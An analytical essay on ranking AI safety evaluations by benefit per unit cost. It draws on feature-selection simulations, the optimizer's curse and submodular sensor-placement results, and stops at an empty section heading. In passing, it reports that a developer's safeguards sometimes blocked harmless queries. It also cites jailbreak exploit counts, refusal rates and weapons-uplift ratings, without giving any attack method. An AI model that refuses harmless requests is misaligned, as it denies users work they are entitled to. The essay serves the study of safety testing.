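# Ranking AI safety evaluations by benefit per unit cost: does it favour cheap, uninformative tests?

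## The choice between cheap and costly safety evaluations

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether its safeguards hold. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model, add safeguards first, or hold it back. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk.

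OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company acts on evaluation results, using two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protection. The company's leadership then decides.

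A developer often has options between releasing a model freely and withholding it. In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, explains that the company thought the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Safeguards can also affect harmless requests. When Anthropic launched an earlier version in June, it sent queries on some topics to a weaker model, and *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that this would sometimes catch harmless ones. A developer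 can therefore lose by overestimating a model's danger as well as by underestimating it.

### Three kinds of evaluation

The September system card has an example of each of the three main kinds of evaluation, all of them concerned with biology.

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software runs and scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and CAIS, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, many of which involve images. Experts who took it averaged 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Writing good questions takes expert labour, but reusing them to test another model costs little beyond computing time.

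A red-team exercise is an attempt by people or software to make a model fail or misbehave. Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to work out catastrophic scenarios with a model's help, mostly using a version without the usual refusals. The experts then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight that a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, which shows that a small panel's result depends heavily on who is on it.

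Red-teaming can also be much larger in scale and more automated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already on the market. OpenAI uses software to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

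A human study is an evaluation that needs paid participants or experts, such as a randomised trial or hand grading. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans and could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view said the task would have been impossible without the model. (Anthropic calls this exercise a kind of red-teaming, but nobody in it was trying to make the model misbehave.)

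The company ran a larger version in November for the next model, Mythos 5.2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days unaided.

An uplift trial compares people who use a model with people who work alone, which gives stronger evidence than participants' opinions about what they could have done alone. Anthropic ran two such trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In the virology trial, the control group's mean score was 0.27, and participants with the model reached as much as 0.68, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results.

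### Why developers cannot run everything

A 16-hour exercise takes two working days of each participant's time, in addition to the work of recruiting the teams, designing the task and grading the plans. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) divides the burden of an evaluation into the resources it consumes and its intrusiveness. The resources include the work of developing the test and the computing power, time and people needed for each run. An evaluation is intrusive if, for example, outsiders need access to sensitive parts of the model or the model's deployment is interrupted.

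Automated tests also become expensive if the developer wants to know how often a model will fail under repeated use. Benchmark-style testing typically runs each prompt once or three times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that so few samples cannot yield an estimate of this failure rate, and proposes running identical prompts many times. If each run of a prompt independently has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, three runs will miss the fault about 97% of the time. Three hundred runs will miss it about 5% of the time, but they cost a hundred times as much.

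Time also limits the choice of evaluation. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. New versions also come quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 followed 84 days later, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared 69 days after that. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory testing period before a developer may use a new model even inside the company. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, which is longer than either gap between the Fable releases. The longer period is meant to catch problems that are hard to bring out in a short test, such as those that emerge over long tasks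 or among many cooperating agents.

Developers already choose which evaluations to run. OpenAI relies on automated tests to keep up with frequent updates, and also uses slower "deep dives" by experts. Anthropic may leave out uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because it considers them unlikely to change the risk assessment. What a developer leaves out matters a good deal because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges, even the full range of current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

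### The benefit-cost ratio

An obvious rule for choosing is to buy as much as possible with each unit of money or time. The benefit-cost ratio (BCR) of a test is its estimated benefit divided by its cost:

BCR = estimated benefit / cost

The developer ranks the tests by this ratio and works down the list until the budget runs out.

A common measure of benefit is how much a test result reduces uncertainty on average, in bits. If a model is equally likely to be able or unable to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, a test that always gives the right answer provides one bit of information. A coin toss provides none, and real tests fall in between.

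Suppose two tests would each supply 0.2 bits about the cyberattack question, but one costs $2,000 and the other $20,000. Their ratios are 0.1 and 0.01 bits per thousand dollars. The developer should clearly take the cheaper test, which leaves $18,000 for something else. The ratio is appealing because it needs only two numbers for each test, penalizes wasteful spending, and gives the right answer in cases like this one.

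European law already contains a similar idea. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, but proportionality, a general principle of EU law, limits what a regulator may demand of them. Mougan and colleagues explain that, under this principle, an evaluation is "necessary" only if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome.

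But that test settles only the easy cases. Mougan and colleagues apply it to three methods for evaluating whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, which rise in both realism and cost, and conclude that none of the three makes the others unnecessary. To choose among them, the regulator must weigh information against burden. Mougan and colleagues regard this as an open problem, partly because a test may be more informative about one aspect of a risk and less informative about another. The benefit-cost ratio is meant to solve that problem, but it creates difficulties by placing tests of very different power on a single scale.

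A test that supplies 0.05 bits of information for $1,000 would rank above one that supplies 0.6 bits for $40,000, because it yields 0.05 bits per thousand dollars rather than 0.015. Yet a developer who began with one bit of uncertainty and ran only the cheap test would still have 0.95 bits left. The ranking is sound if the developer can use the other $39,000 to buy a dozen more tests that are just as cheap and each add new information, but not if no such tests exist.

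### From choosing features to choosing evaluations

Statisticians face a version of this problem in feature selection, which means choosing which input variables (features) to use to predict an outcome. To predict a disease, for example, a hospital might use a patient's age, a blood test, a scan or a biopsy. Some features are relevant, meaning they carry information about the disease. Others are noise features, which carry none but can look useful by chance in a limited set of records. Features also have acquisition costs, in money, time and sometimes harm to the patient. A popular way to account for these costs is to divide each feature's estimated contribution to the prediction by its cost, but simulations have shown that this can rank cheap noise features above expensive relevant ones.

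The same problem arises when choosing AI safety evaluations. Each evaluation is a feature, and its acquisition cost is the cost of testing. The outcome is the model's true risk, meaning whether it would in fact enable an attack or act harmfully once in use. A noise feature is an evaluation whose score is unrelated to that risk, however precise the score may look.

The developer has less evidence than the hospital for estimating a test's benefit. The hospital can check its records to see which features predicted illness in past patients. The developer has only a few past models and hardly any catastrophes to compare them with, so its estimate must rely more on judgement.

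Suppose a developer ranks its possible evaluations by estimated benefit divided by cost and runs them in order, starting with the highest-ranked. Under what conditions does it end up with cheap tests that provide little information, when the same budget would have paid for a set of evaluations that led to a better decision?

### Three ways the ratio could mislead

Three separate faults could produce that result, and curing one of them leaves the others in place.

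**Benefits are estimated with error.** Dividing by a small cost magnifies the error along with the estimate. Suppose the $1,000 test above is actually worthless, and its 0.05 bits are an artefact of limited data. The $40,000 test would have to supply 2 bits to equal its ratio, but the answer to a yes-or-no question holds at most one, so no test at that price could overtake the worthless one. Modest errors are plausible. When Anthropic updated its implementation of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and an estimate of how well the test separates models would partly reflect noise if it were based on such scores.

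Ranking tests by benefit per unit cost can fail even if every estimate is exact, because tests can be indivisible or overlap. Suppose the developer has a budget of $40,000 and the same two tests, with their benefits now correctly known. The ranking puts the cheap test first, which leaves $39,000, too little for the other. The developer gets 0.05 bits when it could have had 0.6, and it cannot spend the remaining money on part of a human study and expect most of the answer. When tests overlap, the benefit of each depends on which others the developer has already run. Anthropic's card describes three automated evaluations that all bear on whether a model can help with known biological weapons. A developer that scores each as if it were the only one will count some of the same information more than once.

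**The ratio measures the wrong benefit.** Even if the arithmetic is correct and the tests are fully separable, the numerator can be a score that poorly reflects the risk. For example, Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, because it increasingly doubts that the results indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

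A score can also be accurate but make no difference to what the developer does. Bits measure how much a test reduces uncertainty, whether or not any decision depends on it. A test's decision value is how much it lowers the expected loss of the decision it informs. Anthropic's reason for skipping some uplift trials is in effect a judgement that their decision value would be low. Expensive tests can have low decision value as easily as cheap ones. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what kind of higher number would have crossed it. If no result of the 16-hour exercise would have changed the safeguards, its decision value was zero, regardless of its cost or how much the graders learned.

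## How dividing by cost lifts noise above signal

Dividing by a small cost magnifies chance errors in a test's estimated benefit, which can make a cheap, worthless test look good. This could not happen if a developer knew the exact benefit of every test. Zero divided by any cost is still zero, so a test with no benefit would rank below every test with some.

Jagdhuber (2020), in *Modelling with Feature Costs under a Total Cost Budget Constraint*, describes this problem in feature selection. The gain from a feature is the amount by which it improves a model's predictions. Any estimate of the gain differs from the true gain by some chance error, so the benefit-cost ratio has two parts:

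estimated gain / cost = true gain / cost + chance error / cost

A noise feature's true gain is zero or slightly negative, because fitting a model to an irrelevant variable can make its predictions worse. If its ratio of measured gain to cost is positive, the positive value comes entirely from chance error, and the same error produces a larger ratio when the cost is smaller.

Now suppose a relevant feature costs θ times as much as a noise feature. The noise feature ranks higher if

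estimated gain of the noise feature > estimated gain of the relevant feature / θ

When costs are equal (θ = 1), a noise feature ranks as high as the relevant feature only if its estimated gain happens to be as large. At θ = 100, it needs only a hundredth of that gain. Its estimated gain must still be positive, because a negative number divided by a small cost stays negative, and this limits how often noise can rank first.

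### A simulation with known noise

Jagdhuber and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Implications on Feature Detection when using the Benefit-Cost Ratio*, measured the effect on artificial data, where they knew which features were relevant. In each data set, the outcome depended on 1 to 10 relevant features and not on another 1, 10 or 50 noise features. For each feature separately, they fitted a linear regression (a straight-line prediction of the outcome from that feature) to 100 training cases. They then measured how much the feature reduced the typical prediction error on 1,000 new test cases.

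To represent cost, they divided the gains of the relevant features by a θ of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and left the gains of the noise features alone. The rule picked whichever feature then had the highest value, or none if no gain was positive. They repeated each combination of settings 1,000 times, with effect sizes from 0 to 0.5. (An effect size of 0.5 means that raising the feature by one standard deviation raises the outcome by half the standard deviation of its random scatter.)

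With one relevant feature, one noise feature and equal costs, the rule picked the relevant feature almost every time once that feature's effect size reached about 0.3. As θ rose, effect size had less influence on whether the rule picked the relevant feature. At θ = 1,000, the rule picked noise about equally often whatever the effect size, and with 50 noise features it picked noise almost every time.

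A relevant feature with an effect size of 0.2 can lower the typical prediction error from about 1.02 to 1.00, a gain of 0.02. When a single noise feature shows a positive gain in this set-up, it is usually a few ten-thousandths. Dividing 0.02 by 10 leaves 0.002, which still beats most single noise features but not always the luckiest of 50. Dividing 0.02 by 100 leaves 0.0002, which a single lucky noise feature can easily beat.

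For very large θ, the relevant feature's ratio is so close to zero that noise comes first whenever any noise feature has a positive estimated gain, which becomes more likely as the number of noise features grows. When Jagdhuber and Rahnenführer set the effect size to zero, making both features in the simplest case useless, the rule picked neither in almost 70% of runs. This implies that a single noise feature shows a positive gain about one time in six. The rate is well below half because a pattern learned by chance from the training cases usually worsens predictions on fresh cases. At that rate, at least one of ten noise features will show a positive gain about 85% of the time, and at least one of fifty almost always will. Checking features on fresh data therefore gives real protection against one cheap noise feature but only weak protection against many.

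Jagdhuber points out that even a θ of 1,000 can arise by accident. Some features are free, and other researchers have suggested giving them a tiny nominal cost to avoid dividing by zero. The same could happen with safety evaluations if a developer counts only the computing time needed to rerun an existing benchmark, which may cost a few dollars.

The simulation puts the ratio at a disadvantage by making every relevant feature cost θ times as much as every noise feature. It also covers only linear regression and only the first feature picked, not the whole set that a budget would allow.

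### A test on real e-mails

The two statisticians later ran a second simulation on real data from Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 e-mails described by 57 numerical features, such as how often certain words appear. They chose six features as the relevant ones, gave each an effect size of 0.25, and generated an artificial outcome from them. They then used the rule to pick one feature, with about two-thirds of the e-mails for training and the rest for testing.

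When all features cost the same, the rule picked one of the six relevant features in all 1,000 runs. When relevant features cost 2.16 times as much as the others (θ = 2.16), it did so in only about half of the runs, and at θ = 5 it did so in 0.6%. The fall was already statistically significant at θ = 1.1, where relevant features cost only 10% more than the others.

Chance error alone probably cannot explain such a steep fall. A relevant feature with an effect size of 0.25 reduces the mean squared error by about 0.06 (0.25 squared). With more than 1,500 test e-mails, a feature unrelated to the outcome would reduce it by only about 0.001 by chance, and the largest chance reduction among the other 51 features might be a few times that. Even divided by 5, the relevant feature's reduction would be about 0.012, so that feature should usually rank first.

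A more likely explanation is that the features of real e-mails are correlated. Some words tend to appear together, so a feature that played no part in generating the outcome can still help to predict it if it rises and falls with several that did. Jagdhuber, Lang and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Feature Selection Methods for Cost-Constrained Classification in Random Forests*, note that in their own simulations a feature with no effect of its own is not necessarily noise once features are correlated. The gain from a feature grows with the square of its effect, so a substitute with half the apparent effect offers a quarter of the gain, and it will rank above the original if it costs less than a quarter as much.

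If that is what happened, many of the "noise" features that the rule picked were cheap substitutes with weaker but real information, and choosing them might have been sensible on a small budget. The e-mail study is good evidence that modest price differences can overturn a ranking, but weaker evidence that worthless features will rank highest.

### The same calculation for safety evaluations

Suppose a developer is comparing an informative evaluation with a worthless one, and estimates the benefit of each with the same standard error (the typical size of the chance error). The worthless evaluation has a true benefit of zero, and the informative one has a true benefit of three standard errors, which is large enough that the developer would rarely mistake it for zero.

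If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the worthless evaluation has the higher ratio with probability

Φ(−3 / √(1 + θ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This is about 2% when the two evaluations cost the same. It rises to 38% if the informative one costs ten times as much, and to 49% if it costs a hundred times as much. The limit is 50%, because half of the worthless evaluation's estimates fall below zero. (The limit in the regression simulation was lower because the check on fresh data pushed most noise features' estimates below zero.)

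The developer may also have several worthless evaluations to choose from, and chance could inflate the estimate for any of them. The table shows the probability that at least one outranks the informative evaluation.

| Cost factor θ | 1 worthless option | 3 worthless options | 10 worthless options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 38% | 76% | 99% |
| 100 | 49% | 87% | over 99% |

A tenfold cost difference and ten worthless options would both be unremarkable in safety testing, but together they make a worthless test almost certain to rank first. Either one alone affects the ranking much less. With ten worthless options at equal cost, the informative evaluation still ranks first about 90% of the time.

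Better estimates would help, but the developer would need about 50 times as much data to bring the error rate at θ = 10 with one worthless option back down to 2%. The informative evaluation's true benefit would have to be about 21 standard errors instead of three, and standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases. The relevant cases are past models whose true risk is known, and a developer has few of them. Running a cheap benchmark more often would give a more precise score for each model, but would not show whether models with high scores are more dangerous.

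The calculation also assumes equal errors. If the developer had much stronger evidence about the cheap evaluation than about the expensive one, the cheap evaluation's chance error would be smaller, and so would the distortion.

Measuring benefit in bits can make matters worse. The obvious way to estimate how much information a test provides is to tabulate past results against past outcomes and measure how closely they are related. That estimate can never be negative, and in a small sample it is usually above zero, even for a coin toss. With 20 past models, a worthless pass/fail test will appear to provide about 0.04 bits on average. At a price of $1,000, it would on average outrank the $40,000 test from the earlier example. Statisticians can subtract the expected bias, but the chance variation around it remains.

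### Why many cheap candidates make it worse

Adding candidates inflates the highest estimate whatever the candidates cost. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The option with the highest estimate usually ranks first partly by luck, so it tends to turn out worse than expected. *Optimizer's curse*, a reference page for the effective altruism community, quotes an example from Smith and Winkler, who introduced the idea. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With ten options it would be about 1.5, and with fifty about 2.2.

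Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value is likely to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites evidence that groups of three or four bidders earned part of the profit theory predicted, whereas groups of six or seven lost money.

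Dividing by cost adds to the curse because it makes the errors unequal. If two benefit estimates have the same standard error but one test costs a tenth as much, the standard error of its benefit-cost ratio is ten times as large. Picking the highest estimate favours options with large errors, since they can be overestimated by more. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with a toy model in which speculative charitable projects are no better on average than well-studied ones, but the errors in their estimates are four times as large. Picking the highest estimate selects a speculative project 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and ignoring the speculative projects would save nearly twice as many lives. The 93% does not carry over directly to cheap tests, because a low cost also raises the true ratio of any test that has some benefit, whereas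 for a worthless test it raises only the error.

Real benefit-cost ratios can have the same problem. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines estimates of the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government spending on American social programmes. Among eight programmes for people over 25, a package of employment services had the highest estimate, $1.39, with a standard error of $1.11. A health insurance programme for single adults had an estimate of $1.16, with a standard error of only $0.04. A rule that picks the highest ratio puts the whole budget into employment services. Yet on these figures alone, and assuming normal errors, the chance that employment services are the better of the two is only about 58%. The paper proposes a rule that penalises imprecise estimates. Its example shows that a published ranking by ratio can depend heavily on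 its least certain entry, but not how much of the uncertainty comes from dividing by cost.

Selecting by noisy estimates can lead a decision-maker to choose the wrong option and to overstate the value of whatever it chooses, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats as separate problems. A developer could make both mistakes. In the case with ten worthless evaluations and θ = 10, the top-ranked one would have an estimated benefit of about 1.5 standard errors, half the true benefit of the informative evaluation. The developer would have picked a useless test and recorded it as fairly useful and very good value.

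### When the ratio works better than ignoring cost

A developer still has reason to consider cost. Jagdhuber, Lang and colleagues (2020) found in *Cost-Constrained feature selection in binary classification* that the plain ratio of benefit to cost often did better than a cost-blind method when the budget was tight. They simulated the search for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease, using 500 cases in two classes. Unlike the study of single picks, their simulation followed the selection until the budget ran out.

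Both methods started with no features and added one at a time. The cost-blind method added the feature that most improved the model, while the ratio method added the one with the largest improvement per unit of cost. Both considered only features that still fitted the budget, and stopped when no remaining feature seemed to help. The team drew the costs at random between 0.1 and 1, and in most settings a feature's cost was unrelated to its relevance.

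| Setting | Relevant features found: cost-blind | Relevant features found: ratio | Share of picks that were relevant: cost-blind | Share of picks that were relevant: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: 30 of 300 features relevant, budget for at most a third of them | 19.2% | 29.1% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| H: like C, but relevant features cost more on average | 24.0% | 27.9% | 91.2% | 85.7% |
| F: 20 of 1,500 relevant, budget for at most half of them | 34.4% | 40.2% | 93.9% | 68.2% |
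| E: 15 of 1,500 relevant, budget for twice as many | 79.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 37.9% |

In Setting C, the budget could buy at most 10 of the 30 relevant features. The ratio method found almost nine on average and the cost-blind method fewer than six. All the relevant features were equally informative, so the best strategy was to buy the cheapest of them, which the cost-blind method could not favour. The ratio method also selected a little more noise, but its models still made better predictions. In all eight tight-budget settings for which the team reported these figures, the ratio method found more of the relevant features.

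Setting E had a loose budget, and the result was the opposite. The ratio method picked about 27 features, of which only about 10 were relevant. The cost-blind method picked about 17, of which about 12 were relevant. The team used a standard score, the Akaike information criterion, to decide whether a feature improved the model. An irrelevant feature passes that test by chance about 16% of the time, so more than 200 of the 1,485 noise features would have looked worth adding at the start. The ratio method tended to pick very cheap noise features before relevant features that cost more, even though the loose budget made economising unnecessary. It did better when the team added a constant to every cost.

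The share of relevant picks also fell sharply in Setting F, from 93.9% to 68.2%. Setting F had as many features as Setting E but a tight budget, so a loose budget was not the only cause. The ratio method still selected slightly more of the relevant features, but it also selected about one noise feature for every two relevant ones.

Setting H is the closest to the earlier simulation, because it links cost to relevance. Relevant features cost 0.7 on average and noise features 0.4, which gives a θ of about 1.75. The ratio method still found more relevant features, but its lead shrank from about ten percentage points in Setting C to about four. Part of the reason may be that the relevant features differed less in cost, so there were fewer cheap ones to find.

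These settings help to reconcile the two sets of results. Dividing by cost mainly helps to find the cheaper informative options when informative and worthless options cost about the same on average. If the informative options cost much more as a group, it mainly pushes them down the ranking.

The team also tried the methods on real data about 3,751 molecules, with 1,776 features and simulated costs. The ratio method and its variants made the best predictions. When the team doubled the budget, the plain ratio's accuracy fell slightly. Some of the other methods improved but did not surpass it.

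The pattern is less clear for more flexible models. Jagdhuber and colleagues tested random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found that neither the plain ratio nor a cost-blind rule was generally better on artificial data. In one setting, the cost-blind rule was better with one measure of benefit, the ratio was better with another, and they were about equal with a third. On six real data sets, again with simulated costs, the ratio ranked better on average. Random forests usually ignore noise features, so buying a few of them wastes money but does little damage to the predictions. A worthless safety test could do more harm, because a developer might take a good result as a reason to release the model.

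The best evidence for the ratio with realistic costs comes from medicine. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, trained neural networks to estimate how many bits each possible measurement of a patient would add to what was already known. The system then chose the measurement with the most bits per unit cost. One task was to predict the onset of dementia, with costs in seconds of testing time. The other was to predict which emergency patients would need a breathing tube, with costs estimated by a physician. In both tasks, a system that used the true costs throughout predicted better at the same total cost than one that treated all measurements as equally costly.

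The ratio suited the conditions Gadgil and colleagues worked in. They had patient records from which to learn how informative each measurement was, and their candidates were medical and demographic facts that had a plausible connection with the outcome. They could also replace one expensive measurement with several cheap ones that together gave them as much information. A developer may not know whether its cheap safety tests measure anything relevant.

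The most informative measurement can be expensive. *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) reports an experiment on heart-disease data in which one very informative feature required the patient to take an exercise test. When every feature was assigned the same cost, the selection algorithm favoured those that are expensive in practice. With the real costs, it moved to the cheaper ones. That may well be the right choice for many patients, since the cheap features do carry information about heart disease. It would be wrong if they only appeared to, and the ratio alone doesn't show which is the case.

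## How the ratio fails when tests are indivisible or overlap

Indivisible or overlapping tests can mislead the benefit-cost ratio even when every estimate is exact.

### An example with two sensors

The standard example comes from outbreak detection, which means placing sensors to quickly detect something spreading through a network, such as contamination in a city's water pipes. Leskovec's *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* describes a choice between two sensors with a budget of B. One costs a tiny amount ε and yields a benefit of 2ε. The other costs the whole budget and yields a benefit of B. Their ratios are 2 and 1, so ranking by benefit per unit cost selects the cheaper sensor first, which leaves slightly too little money for the other. The planner gets a benefit of 2ε instead of B. With a budget of $40,000 and an ε of $100, that is $200 worth of detection instead of $40,000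 worth.

The cheap sensor gives the better return per dollar, but there is only one to buy. The rule would do almost no harm if the planner could spend the remaining money on 99.75% of the expensive sensor. A planner can't easily buy part of a randomised trial either, because a trial with too few participants cannot distinguish a real effect from chance.

Ignoring cost can fail just as badly. *Outbreak Detection in Networks*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes one sensor that costs the whole budget and many others that are almost as good and cost very little. Always choosing the sensor with the largest benefit means spending the whole budget on the expensive one. If each cheap sensor costs 1% of the budget and provides 99% as much benefit, buying 100 of them would give 99 times the benefit. A developer would make the same mistake by spending everything on an expert study of one risk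 when cheap tests could have covered many others nearly as well.

### Running both selections and keeping the better

In 2007 Leskovec and colleagues published a remedy, the CELF algorithm ("cost-effective lazy forward selection"). It selects two sets of sensors, each with the full budget, and keeps the set with the greater total benefit. It ranks sensors by benefit per unit cost for one set and ignores cost for the other. For both sets, a sensor's benefit is what it would add to the sensors already chosen. That amount can only shrink as the set grows, so the algorithm saves time by recalculating it only for the sensors at the top of the list. Ignoring cost leads it to the expensive sensor in the two-sensor example, and using the ratio leads it to the cheap sensors when those are the better choice.

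Leskovec gives the algorithm's guarantee as ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32% of the best possible benefit. The better-known figure of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, is for sensors that all cost the same. A planner facing unequal costs can also guarantee 63% by repeating the ratio selection from every within-budget starting set of up to three sensors and keeping the best result, according to *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), but this takes much more computation.

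CELF's worst case is better than the 32% lower limit. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) proved in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β* that CELF always achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible benefit, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The same guarantee holds for a simpler method, which takes the better of the ratio's selection and the single most valuable item within budget.

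Their worst case combines indivisibility with overlap. The best plan contains two large items, which cost about 46% of the budget each, and one small item. Many cheap "fillers" are also available, each of which duplicates a small part of the other items' benefit at a slightly lower cost per unit of benefit. An evaluator who follows the ratio rule buys fillers until too little of the budget remains for either large item, and so loses the benefit that only the large items could have provided. In safety testing, the large items might be two expert studies, and the fillers a long series of question sets that each cover a small part of what the studies cover.

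This result has some practical lessons for a developer:

- The ratio is much safer when every test is small. If no test costs more than a tenth of the budget, the ratio alone guarantees 59% of the best possible benefit, and the guarantee is still 53% if the limit is a quarter.
- When the next test on the list does not fit the budget, the developer should skip it and continue down the list. Stopping there lowers the guarantee from 42.9% to 36%, even with the check on the best single item.
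- A more thorough check raises the guarantee to 50%. At each stage of the ratio's selection, the developer works out which one further test would add most to the set so far, and it keeps the best of all these combinations.

Real selections can come much closer to the optimum than these limits suggest. Leskovec's team used CELF to choose which of 45,000 blogs to read to catch news stories early, and showed that its selection was within about 13% of the optimum. But when they set a blog's cost by its number of posts, the algorithm picked many small blogs that covered few stories. Restricting the choice to larger blogs gave better results on future stories, perhaps because some small blogs had looked useful by chance.

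When benefits add up without overlap, taking the better of the ratio rule's selection and the best single item guarantees at least half the maximum benefit possible within the budget. *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) attributes this guarantee to the ratio rule alone. This cannot be right as stated, because the benefits in the two-sensor example add up and the ratio rule still achieves almost none of the possible benefit.

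Suppose a developer buys tests from the highest ratio of benefit to cost down, until it reaches one that does not fit its remaining budget. Adding that test would put it over budget, but all the money would have gone to the tests with the highest ratios, so the total benefit would be at least that of the best affordable plan. Either the tests already bought or the one that did not fit must therefore provide at least half the benefit of the best plan.

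All these guarantees assume that a test never becomes more valuable because of the others already chosen. Some evaluations break that assumption. In an uplift trial, the scores of people who use the model mean little without the scores of people who work without it. If the developer ranked the two groups separately, a ratio rule might select neither, so the developer has to treat them as one item.

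### When only the worst failure matters

Some searches are worth only as much as the best result they find. Astudillo and colleagues study Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for the best settings of a system when each trial is expensive. A common rule is to pick the trial with the highest expected improvement per unit cost, where "improvement" is how much a trial beats the best result so far. They prove in Theorem 1 that both this rule and one that ignores cost can do worse than the best policy by an arbitrarily large factor.

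A numerical version of their construction shows why. The best result so far is 0, and the searcher can afford either one expensive trial or 100 cheap ones, which together cost slightly less. Each trial's result is normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the expensive trial and only 0.01 for each cheap one.

The expected improvement is about 0.4 for the expensive trial and 0.004 for a cheap one, but the cheap trial is slightly better per unit cost. The rule therefore selects a cheap trial first. The remaining budget is then too small for the expensive trial, so it all goes to cheap ones. The best of 100 cheap results averages about 0.025, a sixteenth of the expected improvement from the expensive trial. That factor of 16 grows without limit as the cheap trials become more numerous and correspondingly cheaper and less variable.

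If improvements added up, the 100 cheap trials would be worth 100 × 0.004 = 0.4, the same as the expensive trial, and the ratio would be a fair guide. The ratio fails here because the searcher keeps only the largest of the 100 small improvements.

For the cost-blind rule, Astudillo and colleagues make the cheap trials almost as variable as the expensive one. With a standard deviation of 0.99, the best of 100 cheap results would average about 2.5, but the rule still selects the expensive trial, which would yield 0.4 on average.

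The ratio fails in this construction only because the budget is very tight. With 5% more money, a few cheap trials would usually produce a small improvement. That would make further cheap trials look less promising, and the rule would switch to the expensive trial while it could still afford it. However, Astudillo and colleagues also show an example in which the ratio rule has money to spare but still does worse than a rule that plans several steps ahead, because it spends its first two trials in a cheap region that is unlikely to contain the best result.

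Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* that improvement per unit cost works well on many practical problems. Their alternative gives each trial a fair value, which is how good an existing result would have to be for the trial to stop being worth its cost. If spending the whole budget must bring an expected improvement of at least 0.1, the expensive trial in the numerical example has a fair value of about 0.9 and each cheap trial about 0.009, so the searcher would choose the expensive trial.

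For some safety questions, the benefits of testing add up. If a developer is looking for separate flaws to fix, each new flaw found adds to the benefit, as does each test of an unrelated risk that informs a different safeguard. For other questions, only the maximum matters. A developer may want to know the most serious help that a determined attacker could get from a model, and finding a hundred mild failures would not show whether a severe one exists. The same is true of measuring a model's peak capability, which is the best performance that testers can draw out of it.

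A developer who wants to find a model's most severe failure should consider how severe a failure each method could reveal. If automated prompts produce only mild failures, an expert red-team exercise may be worth its price even though it finds fewer failures per dollar. Thousands of cheap automated attempts may be the better purchase if they can produce failures almost as severe as those the experts find.

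### How overlap limits cheap tests

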